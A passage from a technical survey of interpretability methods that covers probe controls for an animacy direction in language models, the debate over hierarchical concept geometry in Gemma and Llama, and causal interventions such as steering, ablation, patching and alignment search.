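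Five English speakers described pictures. They chose the passive 96 per cent of the time when both nouns were animate, and 63 per cent when only the agent was, as with a woman punching a sandbag. When the agent was inanimate, they chose it 95 per cent of the time for balloons lifting a boy and 82 per cent for balloons lifting a box. Li and colleagues then measured the surprisal of active and passive versions in 384 short contexts. Across the four combinations, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.98 for DistilGPT-2, a small model, and −0.66 for GPT-Neo.

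Li and colleagues argue that some models are sensitive to animacy in a way their training text can't explain. They took more than 8,000 sentences from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data and found that the share of passives in each combination of animate and inanimate nouns was a poor predictor of what people or DistilGPT-2 preferred. But their percentages imply that only 107 relevant clauses appeared in the sample (1.34 per cent of the sentences), of which five had two animate nouns and two had an animate noun with an inanimate agent. Two clauses are too few to estimate the share of passives. Each correlation between models and people rests on only four points, and the results depend on the method. DistilGPT-2 accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the human answers when Li and colleagues measured surprisal, but only about 12 per cent when they asked it to choose between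 the active and passive versions.

The most useful result for fitting a direction is that two thirds of the clauses in the corpus combined an inanimate noun with an animate agent. Animacy and role will therefore be correlated in nouns labeled from randomly chosen text, and a researcher will have to write or select sentences to fill the rare combinations.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Once the probe works, several controls can rule out uninteresting reasons for its success. The simplest is to shuffle the labels in the training data, train the probe again and test it on the correct labels. Its accuracy should fall to chance. When Abdelwahab and colleagues did this with their probes for ambition, envy and two other concepts, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent in all seven models, as it did when they kept the labels and randomised the input text. These results show that the probe's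 accuracy depends on a real relation between activations and labels, but not which relation, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with subject position and personhood as thoroughly as their link with animacy.

A probe could also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Each word type gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be A and "teacher" always B. Only a probe that recognises individual words can learn such labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

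$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was barely more accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorising. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

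An animacy study can use the same test to check for memorisation, which is a serious possibility because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred nouns. The test works only if the nouns in the test sentences also occur in training. If they are all new, accuracy on the control task automatically falls to chance, and selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

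Two later papers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task isn't much like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily the layer's activations reveal word identity, as well as on the probe. The test is still useful for animacy, where the probe might simply memorise nouns.

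A control can also target one suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed internal states. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases.

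For animacy, one would shuffle the labels among subjects and, separately, among objects. Suppose the sample is half subjects and half objects, with 80 per cent of the subjects and 30 per cent of the objects animate. A probe that detects only grammatical position can be right 75 per cent of the time by calling every subject animate and every object inanimate. A control probe can do equally well on the shuffled labels. An accuracy of 95 per cent on the real labels would therefore show that the probe detects something besides position, but 76 per cent would be almost no evidence of this.

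### Smaller probes

Restricting a probe's size limits how much it can memorise or compute on its own. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of one probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on parts of speech hardly changed, but accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help consistently, and one probe became less selective with it.

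Abdelwahab and colleagues instead shrank the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept only the first few directions. They calculated these directions from neutral template sentences so that the compression couldn't be tailored to the concept. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition was right 74 per cent of the time with 20 weights, 78 per cent with 40, 80 per cent with 80, and 91 per cent with all 4,096. A probe with 80 weights can memorise little about thousands of examples, so most of its success must come from the activations.

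This control does not test for confounds, which can be as simple as the concept. A probe with two weights can learn (2, 2) from "teacher" and "hammer". Abdelwahab and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between what a probe learns and what the activations encode is a matter of degree, so some of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

### Held-out categories

A random split puts some sentences about teachers in training and others in the test, so it can't show whether the direction works for anything except people. A researcher can check this by leaving whole categories out of training, for instance by fitting on people and tools and testing on birds, fish, statues and dolls. In the four-noun example, this test shows that the direction (2, 2) doesn't separate the dog from the doll, because both score 0. With the 90 per cent sample, both would pass on accuracy, so it is better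 to report the scores for each category.

Abdelwahab and colleagues split their examples at random and warn that this may make their accuracy figures too high, because one language model wrote all the examples from similar prompts. Testing a direction in another language is stricter. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, a 2021 model, using English sentences about "she" and "he". Only one of the existing methods he tried produced a direction that worked on harder sentences and, to some extent, on French ones.

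A held-out set can also be too easy. Noël's scoring set, which other researchers had used before, contrasts artificial multiple-choice questions with requests from real users. The questions and requests look so different that a direction with no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of each published score. An animacy test would have the same flaw if all the animals were in nature writing and all the tools in instruction manuals. Passing a good version of the test rules out a direction that works only for the categories used in training, but a direction that tracks some other property shared by all the animate categories would pass too.

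### Matched pairs

The strictest control is to build the examples in pairs that differ only in the property under study. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one passage that expressed the concept and one that didn't, both with the structure of the original. They then used a separate prompt to relabel every passage according to a written definition. They had refined this prompt until its labels agreed with people's on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 examples. They kept only the pairs whose two passages received opposite labels, which left 11,854 passages for the concept of ambition.

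In one template, Miss Anstice says with decision that she wants the girls to understand something. In the passage with ambition, a confident Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year." In the passage without it, Sarah wants the followers to see a post. The two passages have a similar structure, but they differ in name, verb and number as well as in ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues concede that such differences could reveal the label.

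Abdelwahab and colleagues report that a probe on the average of the vectors entering the first layer was right 87 per cent of the time. These vectors don't depend on context, so their average amounts to a list of the words in the passage. The probe may have relied on words like "aim" and "million" that give the label away. This explanation is at least as plausible as their conclusion that simple averaging is enough to detect the concept in short texts. The later layers do contribute something, because in longer stories averages stopped working while activations at single words still rose and fell with the concept. But a study should always report the score from the list of words, because only accuracy above that level is evidence about anything the model has computed.

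Pairs for animacy can use words with two meanings, such as "mouse". But in a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at "mouse" is identical in "The mouse was hungry" and "The mouse was wireless", because the adjective comes later. The researcher must either take the activation at a later word or write "the hungry mouse" and "the wireless mouse". The adjectives then differ as well as the meanings, so the set needs many adjectives, and some of them should appear only in the test. It would be better still to use "the grey mouse" after a sentence about cheese or about keyboards, since the words nearest the noun are then the same.

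Fabien lists further limits of matched pairs from his work on gender. Few concepts have natural pairs like "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is". A direction can also pass a test on matched pairs while capturing more than the intended concept, if the extra information doesn't vary in the pairs. And success on hand-written pairs may not carry over to ordinary text. He later reported that his own method worked much less well on web pages where a program had swapped the pronouns and names, while the simple difference of means still worked reasonably well.

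### Why a correlation remains

If an animacy direction passed all of these controls, chance and memorisation would be very unlikely explanations, and so would subject position, sentence frame and any other property the researcher had balanced. The direction could still track a property that nobody thought of, or one that no sample can separate from animacy, such as being described as having wants, if characters in fables count as animate too.

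Even perfectly balanced examples would not show that the model uses the direction. In GPT-J, a gender probe classified sentences by a direction that, according to Fabien, was not the one the network used to predict words like "her" and "his". Shuffled labels, control tasks, smaller probes, new categories and matched pairs test only the activations at one layer. If someone replaced all the later layers with ones that ignored the animacy direction, the activations at the probed layer would not change, and every control would give the same result.

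## Reading category structure from the geometry

A direction that separates animals from everything else doesn't show how ANIMAL is related to MAMMAL or BIRD. If ANIMAL is part of what MAMMAL means to a model, one might expect the vector for mammals to be a sum that includes the vector for animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, formalize this idea and test it on more than 900 categories. Critics reply that invented categories produce much of the same geometry, so the dispute is about which results depend on what the model has learned.

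### The is_animal vector

The 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch relied on word pairs like "king" and "queen", but no such pairs exist for the concept of being an animal. The newer theory therefore starts from sets of words. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every word in the mammal set is also in the animal set.

As in the earlier paper, the probability of a next word $y$ depends on the dot product of the context's vector $\lambda$ and the word's vector $\gamma(y)$. Park and colleagues change the coordinates of both:

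$$g(y) = A\,(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma_0), \qquad \ell = A^{-\top}\lambda$$

Here $A$ is an invertible matrix and $\bar\gamma_0$ sets the origin. The product $\ell^\top g(y)$ equals $\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$ minus a term that is the same for every word, so the change of coordinates does not affect the output probabilities. The aim is to choose $A$ so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, have perpendicular vectors. The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product in the new coordinates.

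Adding the is_animal vector, $v_{\text{animal}}$, to a context must make animal words more probable. It must also leave unchanged any concept that can vary independently of being an animal, and any contrast among animals, such as mammal against bird. A vector that made animal words more probable mainly by making mammal words more probable would be a mixture of ANIMAL and MAMMAL.

The second requirement is stricter than it sounds. Adding $v_{\text{animal}}$ to a context changes the log odds of one word against another by

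$$\Delta \log \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = v_{\text{animal}}^\top \left(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\right)$$

All animal words, including "dog" and "robin", must have the same dot product with $v_{\text{animal}}$. By the same argument, all other words share a lower value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value 0. Park and colleagues then choose the length of $v_{\text{animal}}$ so that its dot product with each animal word equals the vector's squared length, $\lVert v_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$.

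On this account, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and a penguin is as much a bird as a robin. The definitional theory treats membership the same way, which excludes Rosch's typicality. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to fit the account only approximately, with the scores of animal words clustered around one value, those of other words clustered around 0, and little spread compared with the gap.

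### Why a contrast among animals is perpendicular to ANIMAL

The derivation is easiest to follow if each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Every mammal word is an animal word, so its dot product with $v_{\text{animal}}$ is $\lVert v_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2$, and the average over all mammal words is the same. This is also true of birds. Therefore

$$v_{\text{animal}}^\top (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}) = \lVert v_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 = 0$$

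The difference between the mammal and bird vectors, $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{bird}}$, is perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. Replacing $v_{\text{bird}}$ with $v_{\text{animal}}$ in this difference shows that $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ is also perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

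Park and colleagues prove, without using averages, that $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ is perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. Adding this difference to a context shifts probability from other animals to mammals, so it represents a contrast among animals. If it weren't perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$, adding $v_{\text{animal}}$ would change that contrast, which the definition rules out. This step relies on the causal inner product, which lets us use the same vector to change a context and to compare words.

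A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one vector at each corner. These three vectors form a triangle because, if they lay on a line, any movement along it that raised the probability of fish would also change the odds of mammal against bird.

The proof assumes all these vectors exist. If a perfect is_animal vector exists, the right angles follow from its definition, so the main empirical question is whether a real model has anything close to one.

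### The WordNet tests

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues used the categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers in each vector. That gave them 593 categories of nouns and 364 of verbs. To estimate the matrix $A$, they used whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction:

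$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70 per cent of each category's words and scored the other 30 per cent on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. These results are the best evidence in the paper, because a vector fitted to some animal words can detect others only if the model's vectors for animal words have something in common. The results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

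The fitting method, a version of linear discriminant analysis, looks for a direction along which a category's words have similar scores, so it may make categories look more uniform than they are. If the model represented robins as more typical birds than penguins, this method would tend to hide the difference. Scores varied more with plain averages, so averages would be better for studying typicality.

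Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a contrast between two categories would change the log odds of individual words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Contrast within one category | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
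| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise about 170-fold, while the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word stay the same on average. (Plants are alive, so this contrast isn't an animacy direction.) But with a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds for a typical pair, such as "lizard" against "dog", rise or fall by a factor of about three. An unrelated vector of length one would have a similar effect. Whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two unrelated words has a standard deviation of about 1.41.

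The effects on the target contrasts are also less impressive than they look, because Park and colleagues calculated them with the same words they used to fit the vectors. Even two random categories of 50 words each would differ along the contrast defined by the difference between their averages. If the word vectors are roughly perpendicular, that difference would be about $\sqrt{2048/50 + 2048/50} \approx 9.1$. With 500 words in each category, it would still be about 2.9. The test on held-out words doesn't have this problem.

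### The same right angles from invented categories

Park and colleagues tested the theorem itself by measuring, for each category in the hierarchy, the cosine between its parent's vector and the difference between the category's vector and its parent's. The cosines were close to 0, as predicted, but far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent.

That control rules out the explanation that any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, they are nearly perpendicular, but the cosine between $c - p$ and $p$ is about −0.71 because subtracting $p$ leaves a vector that points partly away from $p$. A cosine near 0 therefore needs another explanation, though it needn't have anything to do with animals.

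Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that the geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. They ran the same analysis on categories of random objects and found the same right angles and polytopes. Words for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, summarise the objection by saying that near-right angles typically arise in high dimensions and whitening can produce them, so they are not specific evidence of learned concepts.

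The effect of whitening follows from its definition. If $n$ words have whitened vectors $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in $d$ dimensions, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2 = d, \qquad \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (g_i^\top g_j)^2 = d$$

After whitening, if the vectors have similar lengths, a typical cosine between two words is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, whatever the words mean. In Gemma-2B that is 0.022, or about one degree from a right angle. Cosines can be much larger before whitening, because the word vectors may vary mostly along a few directions. Some pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", can still have a substantial cosine after whitening, but most can't.

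The rest of the result follows from nesting one category inside another. In an appendix, Park and colleagues give the example of a category containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a larger one that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length $L$, and each category's vector is the average of its word vectors. The larger category's vector then has squared length $L^2/6$. Its dot product with the smaller category's vector is also $L^2/6$, so it is perpendicular to the difference between the two. The theorem therefore holds even for a hierarchy with no recognisable meaning.

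The polytopes are just as easy to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in a plane.

The example of joy and sadness is a weaker objection than the random categories. In Park and colleagues' theory, a word outside a category scores 0 on its vector, so sad words should score 0 on the vector for joy, just as mammal words should score 0 on the vector for birds. The theory would represent the opposition between joy and sadness as the difference between their vectors. Still, if opposites and unrelated categories both have perpendicular vectors, the right angle doesn't distinguish between them.

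Park and colleagues don't discuss this critique, but one of their controls addresses part of it. They estimated each category's vector from its own independent sample of 70 per cent of the words, so some words in the mammal sample were missing from the animal sample. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for shuffled ones. That drop is close to the −0.24 expected for perpendicular word vectors when a subcategory is half the size of its parent. The real vectors didn't show it because animal words share a direction, which can be estimated from any large sample of them. This shared direction is a property of the trained model, but the held-out words had already established almost the same thing.

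The similarity between sister categories is more informative. Park and colleagues found that categories close to each other in WordNet, such as mammals and birds, had similar vectors. Shuffling removed this similarity, although a category's vector still resembled its parent's. The theory doesn't predict that sisters will be similar. Park and colleagues say it does, because both sisters contain the vector for animals, but two vectors can contain the same parent vector in the theorem's sense and still be perpendicular to each other. In the six-word example, this would happen if the category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" had a sister category of "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If mammals and birds have similar vectors, the model has learned something beyond what the theorem requires.

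### Angles depend on the chosen inner product

Park and colleagues also repeated the test after centring the word vectors but not whitening them, and the cosines were no longer close to 0. The hierarchy shows up as right angles under one inner product but not the other, although the model's outputs are the same in both cases.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Let the vector for animals be $(1,0)$ and the contrast between mammals and birds be $(0,1)$, so the two are perpendicular. If we replace every point $(x,y)$ with $(x+y,\,y)$ and adjust the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same, the first vector stays at $(1,0)$ but the contrast becomes $(1,1)$, at 45° to it.

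Yao and colleagues point out that such a change affects probes and steering vectors differently. If $h' = Ah + t$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. In the example, the probe's weights change from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$, and its score for the contrast is still 0, because $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$. Researchers often store both kinds of vector as lists of the same length and compare them by cosine, which assumes a particular inner product.

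This distinction separates the part of Park and colleagues' theory that depends on coordinates from the part that doesn't. They required that adding $v_{\text{animal}}$ to a context leave the odds of mammal words against bird words unchanged. This requirement relates a change in the context to a difference between words, so whether it holds doesn't depend on the coordinate system. One needs an inner product only to turn both into concept vectors and measure the angle between them.

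Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged. The table applies their classification to claims about categories.

| Claim | Coordinate changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The vectors for a group of categories span a space of a given dimension | any invertible linear change, with or without a shift |
| One category's subspace lies inside another's | the same |
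| Category vectors form a triangle or tetrahedron | the same |
| Adding a vector doesn't change the score on a given probe | the same, if the probe changes with the activations |
| Two directions are perpendicular, or have a given cosine | rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling |
| One category is a word's nearest neighbour | the same as for cosines |
| Two categories are a given distance apart | rotations, reflections and shifts |

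Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the angles are facts about one particular model, since training produces one particular set of weights. They reply that anyone who claims more must show that the angles are stable across training runs. They also say that stating the inner product turns the dispute between Park and Golechha into a precise question about which inner product supports the right angles.

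That clarification is useful, but it leaves half of the dispute unresolved. Even if the whitened inner product is the right one, random categories still pass under it. Whitening also requires a choice of how to weight tokens, which the theory doesn't settle. Park and colleagues weight every token equally, so a rare fragment of a word counts as much as "dog". Weighting tokens by frequency would generally give a different covariance matrix and different angles. The similarity between mammals and birds is also a cosine, so it depends on the inner product and would be more convincing if it appeared under several reasonable ones.

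### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) looked for hierarchies of places, people, organisations, research topics and organisms in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. The organisms came from Park and colleagues' data, with 461 items at the lowest level, 87 at the next and 6 at the one above.

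They began with the computation that takes a model from an item to its category. For a prompt like "Osaka is part of", they approximated the step from the activation $s$ at "Osaka" to a later activation $o$ for "Japan" with a linear map, $o \approx Ws + b$. The matrix $W$ is the average rate at which small changes in $s$ change the later activation. They fitted a separate map for each level and subject area, and then ran it backwards to find the direction in the earlier layer that corresponds to each category:

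$$v_c \propto \text{average of } W^\dagger(o - b)$$

$W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The classifier assigned each item to the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. The test branches were left out when fitting the maps, so maps fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania had to work for Asia and Africa. The experiment used only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

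In Llama 3.1 8B, this method assigned organisms to the correct category 72 per cent of the time. A linear classifier reached 55 per cent, even though it had trained on some of the test data, and a simple average of each category's members reached 44 per cent. To test whether the model used these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for an organism's category and added the one for another. This made the model prefer the new category for 57 per cent of the organisms, compared with 28 per cent for the linear classifier's directions and 18 per cent for the averages.

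On a smaller set of items that all four models had answered correctly, the directions identified categories more reliably than they changed answers. Qwen3 14B's directions identified an organism's category 80 per cent of the time but changed the model's answers only 12 per cent of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 per cent. Maps fitted on one subject area also remained fairly accurate on others, but interventions with them succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never. If the directions for organisms were part of a general system for representing hierarchies, the interventions should have transferred better.

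The results also give little support to the idea that one vector carries each category. Performance was best when the inverse map used between 150 and 250 dimensions, in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. This is a small part of the space, but much more than a single dimension. The method's answers were also sometimes inconsistent across levels of the hierarchy. It correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but then placed it among the fish. It put Leping, a city in China, in India and also in Eastern Asia. If the vector for cetaceans contained the vector for mammals, one would expect a dolphin identified as a cetacean to be identified as a mammal too. Two examples can't establish how common such mismatches are, and some may be errors of the linear approximation.

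Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes formed by the category vectors in different areas, using a method that detects features such as clusters and loops. The average distance between the shapes was 1.88 for two hierarchical areas, compared with 4.87 for a hierarchical area and nouns from film reviews, business reviews, programming questions or a general collection of English text. They conclude that hierarchies have a similar shape across areas.

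This comparison is confounded because the hierarchical vectors had gone through the inverse map and then been averaged by category, while the nouns were raw activations from the model. The procedure itself could make the shapes similar. The control that Golechha and colleagues used at the last layer would be better here too. They passed a hierarchy of invented categories through the same steps and checked whether its shape differed from that of the real categories.

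### Natural kinds and arbitrary groupings

Philosophers distinguish natural kinds such as animals from arbitrary groupings such as mammals and tools taken together. The geometry in Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't make this distinction. Suppose that the vectors for mammals, $m$, and for tools, $t$, are perpendicular and have the same length. The vector for "mammal or tool" is their average, $(m+t)/2$. Then

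$$\left(m - \tfrac{m+t}{2}\right)^\top \tfrac{m+t}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\lVert m\rVert^2 - \lVert t\rVert^2\right) = 0$$

MAMMAL-OR-TOOL is therefore a component of MAMMAL in exactly the same sense as ANIMAL is. It also passes the test on held-out words, which a random list of objects would fail. Because mammals and tools are each a real category, new words from either one will score about 1 on the combined vector.

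There are infinitely many ways to split $v_{\text{mammal}}$ into two perpendicular parts, $p$ and $v_{\text{mammal}} - p$, because $p$ can be any point on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $v_{\text{mammal}}$. Park and colleagues say that one could describe the same space with separate vectors for animals, mammals and birds, or with the vector for animals and the differences from it. They prefer the second description because its parts are easier to separate. That is a good reason to use it for analysis, but it isn't evidence that the model builds MAMMAL out of ANIMAL.

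The similarity between sister categories distinguishes ANIMAL from MAMMAL-OR-TOOL. If mammals are closer to birds than to tools, the model's vectors reflect the natural grouping rather than the arbitrary one. But texts usually describe things of the same kind in similar ways. People write about both mammals and birds eating, sleeping and dying, so a model could learn that their names occur in similar contexts without treating them as sharing an underlying nature. Pairs that look alike but differ in kind, such as dolphins and fish, bats and birds, or fool's gold and gold, are more informative. The dolphin in Sakata and colleagues' results is suggestive, because dolphins look and live like fish. A systematic test would need many such cases, matched with ordinary ones for word frequency.

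Set inclusion is also a poor guide to meaning. In Quine's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. A method that identifies a category with its set of words has to give both the same vector. For the same reason, it can't settle the dispute between Putnam and Katz over whether being an animal is part of the meaning of "cat" or only a very well-established fact about cats. Every cat that anyone has found is an animal, so the word sets are nested either way. Separating meaning from fact would require information about properties and how they depend on each other, as well as a list of members. Even then, as Fodor and Lepore argued against Churchland, something other than the animal vector's position would have to make it represent animals.

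The word vectors at the last layer are also limited because each token has only one. The vector for "cat" is the same whether it follows a story about a pet or one in which all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Only the context vector can differ, so testing what the model does with the robot cat requires looking at activations and the effects of altering them.

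## Intervening on the direction

A researcher can find out what the later layers do with a direction by changing an activation partway through the computation, letting the remaining layers run, and comparing the new output with the original. The usual methods all move the activation along a direction, but they differ in how far they move it and how the researcher finds the direction.

### Steering and ablation

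Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction $w$:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If $w$ has length one, the score rises by exactly $\alpha$ and everything perpendicular to $w$ stays the same. If steering at "rock" makes a model more likely to continue "The rock" with "decided", then the direction can push the output towards continuations that suit animate things. But the model may not rely on the direction when it isn't being steered, because a large push can create activations that never occur with ordinary text.

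If steering has no effect, the push may have been too small or applied at too late a layer. The direction may also detect a property without controlling it, as in some of Galeone and Ettorre's cases. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports another case, in which steering was meant to control which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed, such as a request for bulleted lists and a request for numbered ones. The direction that best separated the activations scored only 0.156 for successful steering, and it also caused refusals and repetition. A direction made by averaging several probes' weights scored 0.530.

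Ablation removes the variation along a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction that controls a model's output language, uses the formula

$$h' = h - \left(w^\top (h - \mu)\right) w$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. Every activation then has the average score. A simpler version leaves out $\mu$ and sets the score to 0, which can do needless damage. If nouns normally score between 5 and 7, a score of 6 is ordinary, but the later layers have never had to process a score of 0.

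If a model can no longer choose between "who" and "which" after the ablation, its choice depended on something that varies along $w$, though not necessarily on animacy. If it chooses as well as before, it doesn't need the direction for this task. It may still have used the direction before the ablation, because a second copy of the information may be enough or other components may take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive components can start to contribute when researchers ablate another one.

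Both methods need a control, since any change to an activation might disturb the output. *Steering the Language Axis* repeats the intervention with random directions, scaling the change to match the size of the original. This is especially important for ablation, because activations usually vary little along a random direction, so ablating one changes them far less than ablating $w$ does. Without scaling, the comparison would favour $w$ whatever it represents.

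### Patching and alignment search

Patching takes the new score from another input. If $h_A$ is the activation at "dog" and $h_B$ the activation at "hammer", patching from the first into the second along $w$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + \left(w^\top h_A - w^\top h_B\right) w$$

The hammer now has the dog's score and is otherwise unchanged. If the model now continues "The hammer began to" with "bark" or "run", the difference between the two scores is enough to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the difference isn't enough on its own. The model might combine the score with information in other directions or at other words. Patching has the advantage of using a score the model actually produces, although the model may never produce it together with the rest of the hammer's activation.

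In these three methods the researcher already has a direction. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for one by training on the effects of patching. It starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, such as "decide whether the noun is animate, then choose 'who' or 'which'". If the animacy value for "hammer" were replaced by the value for "teacher", these steps would give "who". The search adjusts a rotation $R$ until patching has the same result in the model:

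$$h_B' = R^\top\left(M R\,h_A + (I - M) R\,h_B\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p\,(y^* \mid h_B')$$

Here $M$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to 0, and $y^*$ is the output the hypothesis predicts. With $k = 1$, the patch is the same as before, and $w$ is the first row of $R$. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model's output matches the prediction. High accuracy means the patch can make the model behave as if it followed the steps in the hypothesis. Low accuracy means the search found no $k$-dimensional subspace at that layer with this effect. The hypothesis may be wrong, $k$ may be too small, or the layer may be a poor choice.

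### The four nouns again

In the four-noun example, where the first coordinate is being animate and the second is looking human, a direction can pass these tests even if it is mislabeled. Suppose a model's output equals the second coordinate, which might determine whether the model mentions a face.

A researcher who fits the direction on "teacher" and "hammer" gets $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and may call it animacy. Steering by $\alpha$ along it raises the output by $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating it moves "teacher" from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the output falls from 1 to 0. Patching from "teacher" into "hammer" raises the output for "hammer" from −1 to 1. All three tests succeed, although the output doesn't depend on animacy. Steering along (1, 0) reveals the mistake because it leaves the output unchanged.

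| Noun | Original output | After ablating (1, 1)/√2 | After steering by 1 along (1, 1)/√2 | After steering by 1 along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 1 | 0 | 1.71 | 1 |
| dog | −1 | −1 | −0.29 | −1 |
| doll | 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 1 |
| hammer | −1 | 0 | −0.29 | −1 |

In a real model, nobody knows the axes in advance, but researchers can use "dog" and "doll" instead. Fitting on all four nouns gives (1, 0), and steering along that direction has no effect. The ablation results also give reason to doubt that the researcher removed animacy, because if the output depended on animacy, removing it should have changed the output for "dog" as well. A control with random directions would not have revealed the problem, since the mixed direction does affect the output more than most directions.

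### Side effects on related properties

Most directions in a real model are neither identical nor perpendicular. If $v$ is the unit direction for a second property, steering along $w$ changes its score as well:

$$v^\top(h + \alpha w) = v^\top h + \alpha\, v^\top w$$

The side effect on the score is $\alpha$ times the cosine between the directions. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether a model's answers change in proportion, with 301 words and 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They fitted each scale's direction from ten pairs of opposites, using the vectors that enter the model's first layer. They then moved the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35 per cent of its length, restored the original length, and asked whether the model associated winter more with kindness or with cruelty.

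In three Gemma models, intervening on one scale's direction also shifted answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, answers on the most closely aligned scales shifted by about 10 percentage points. Many pairs of scales were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine between two scales also correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings of words on those scales.

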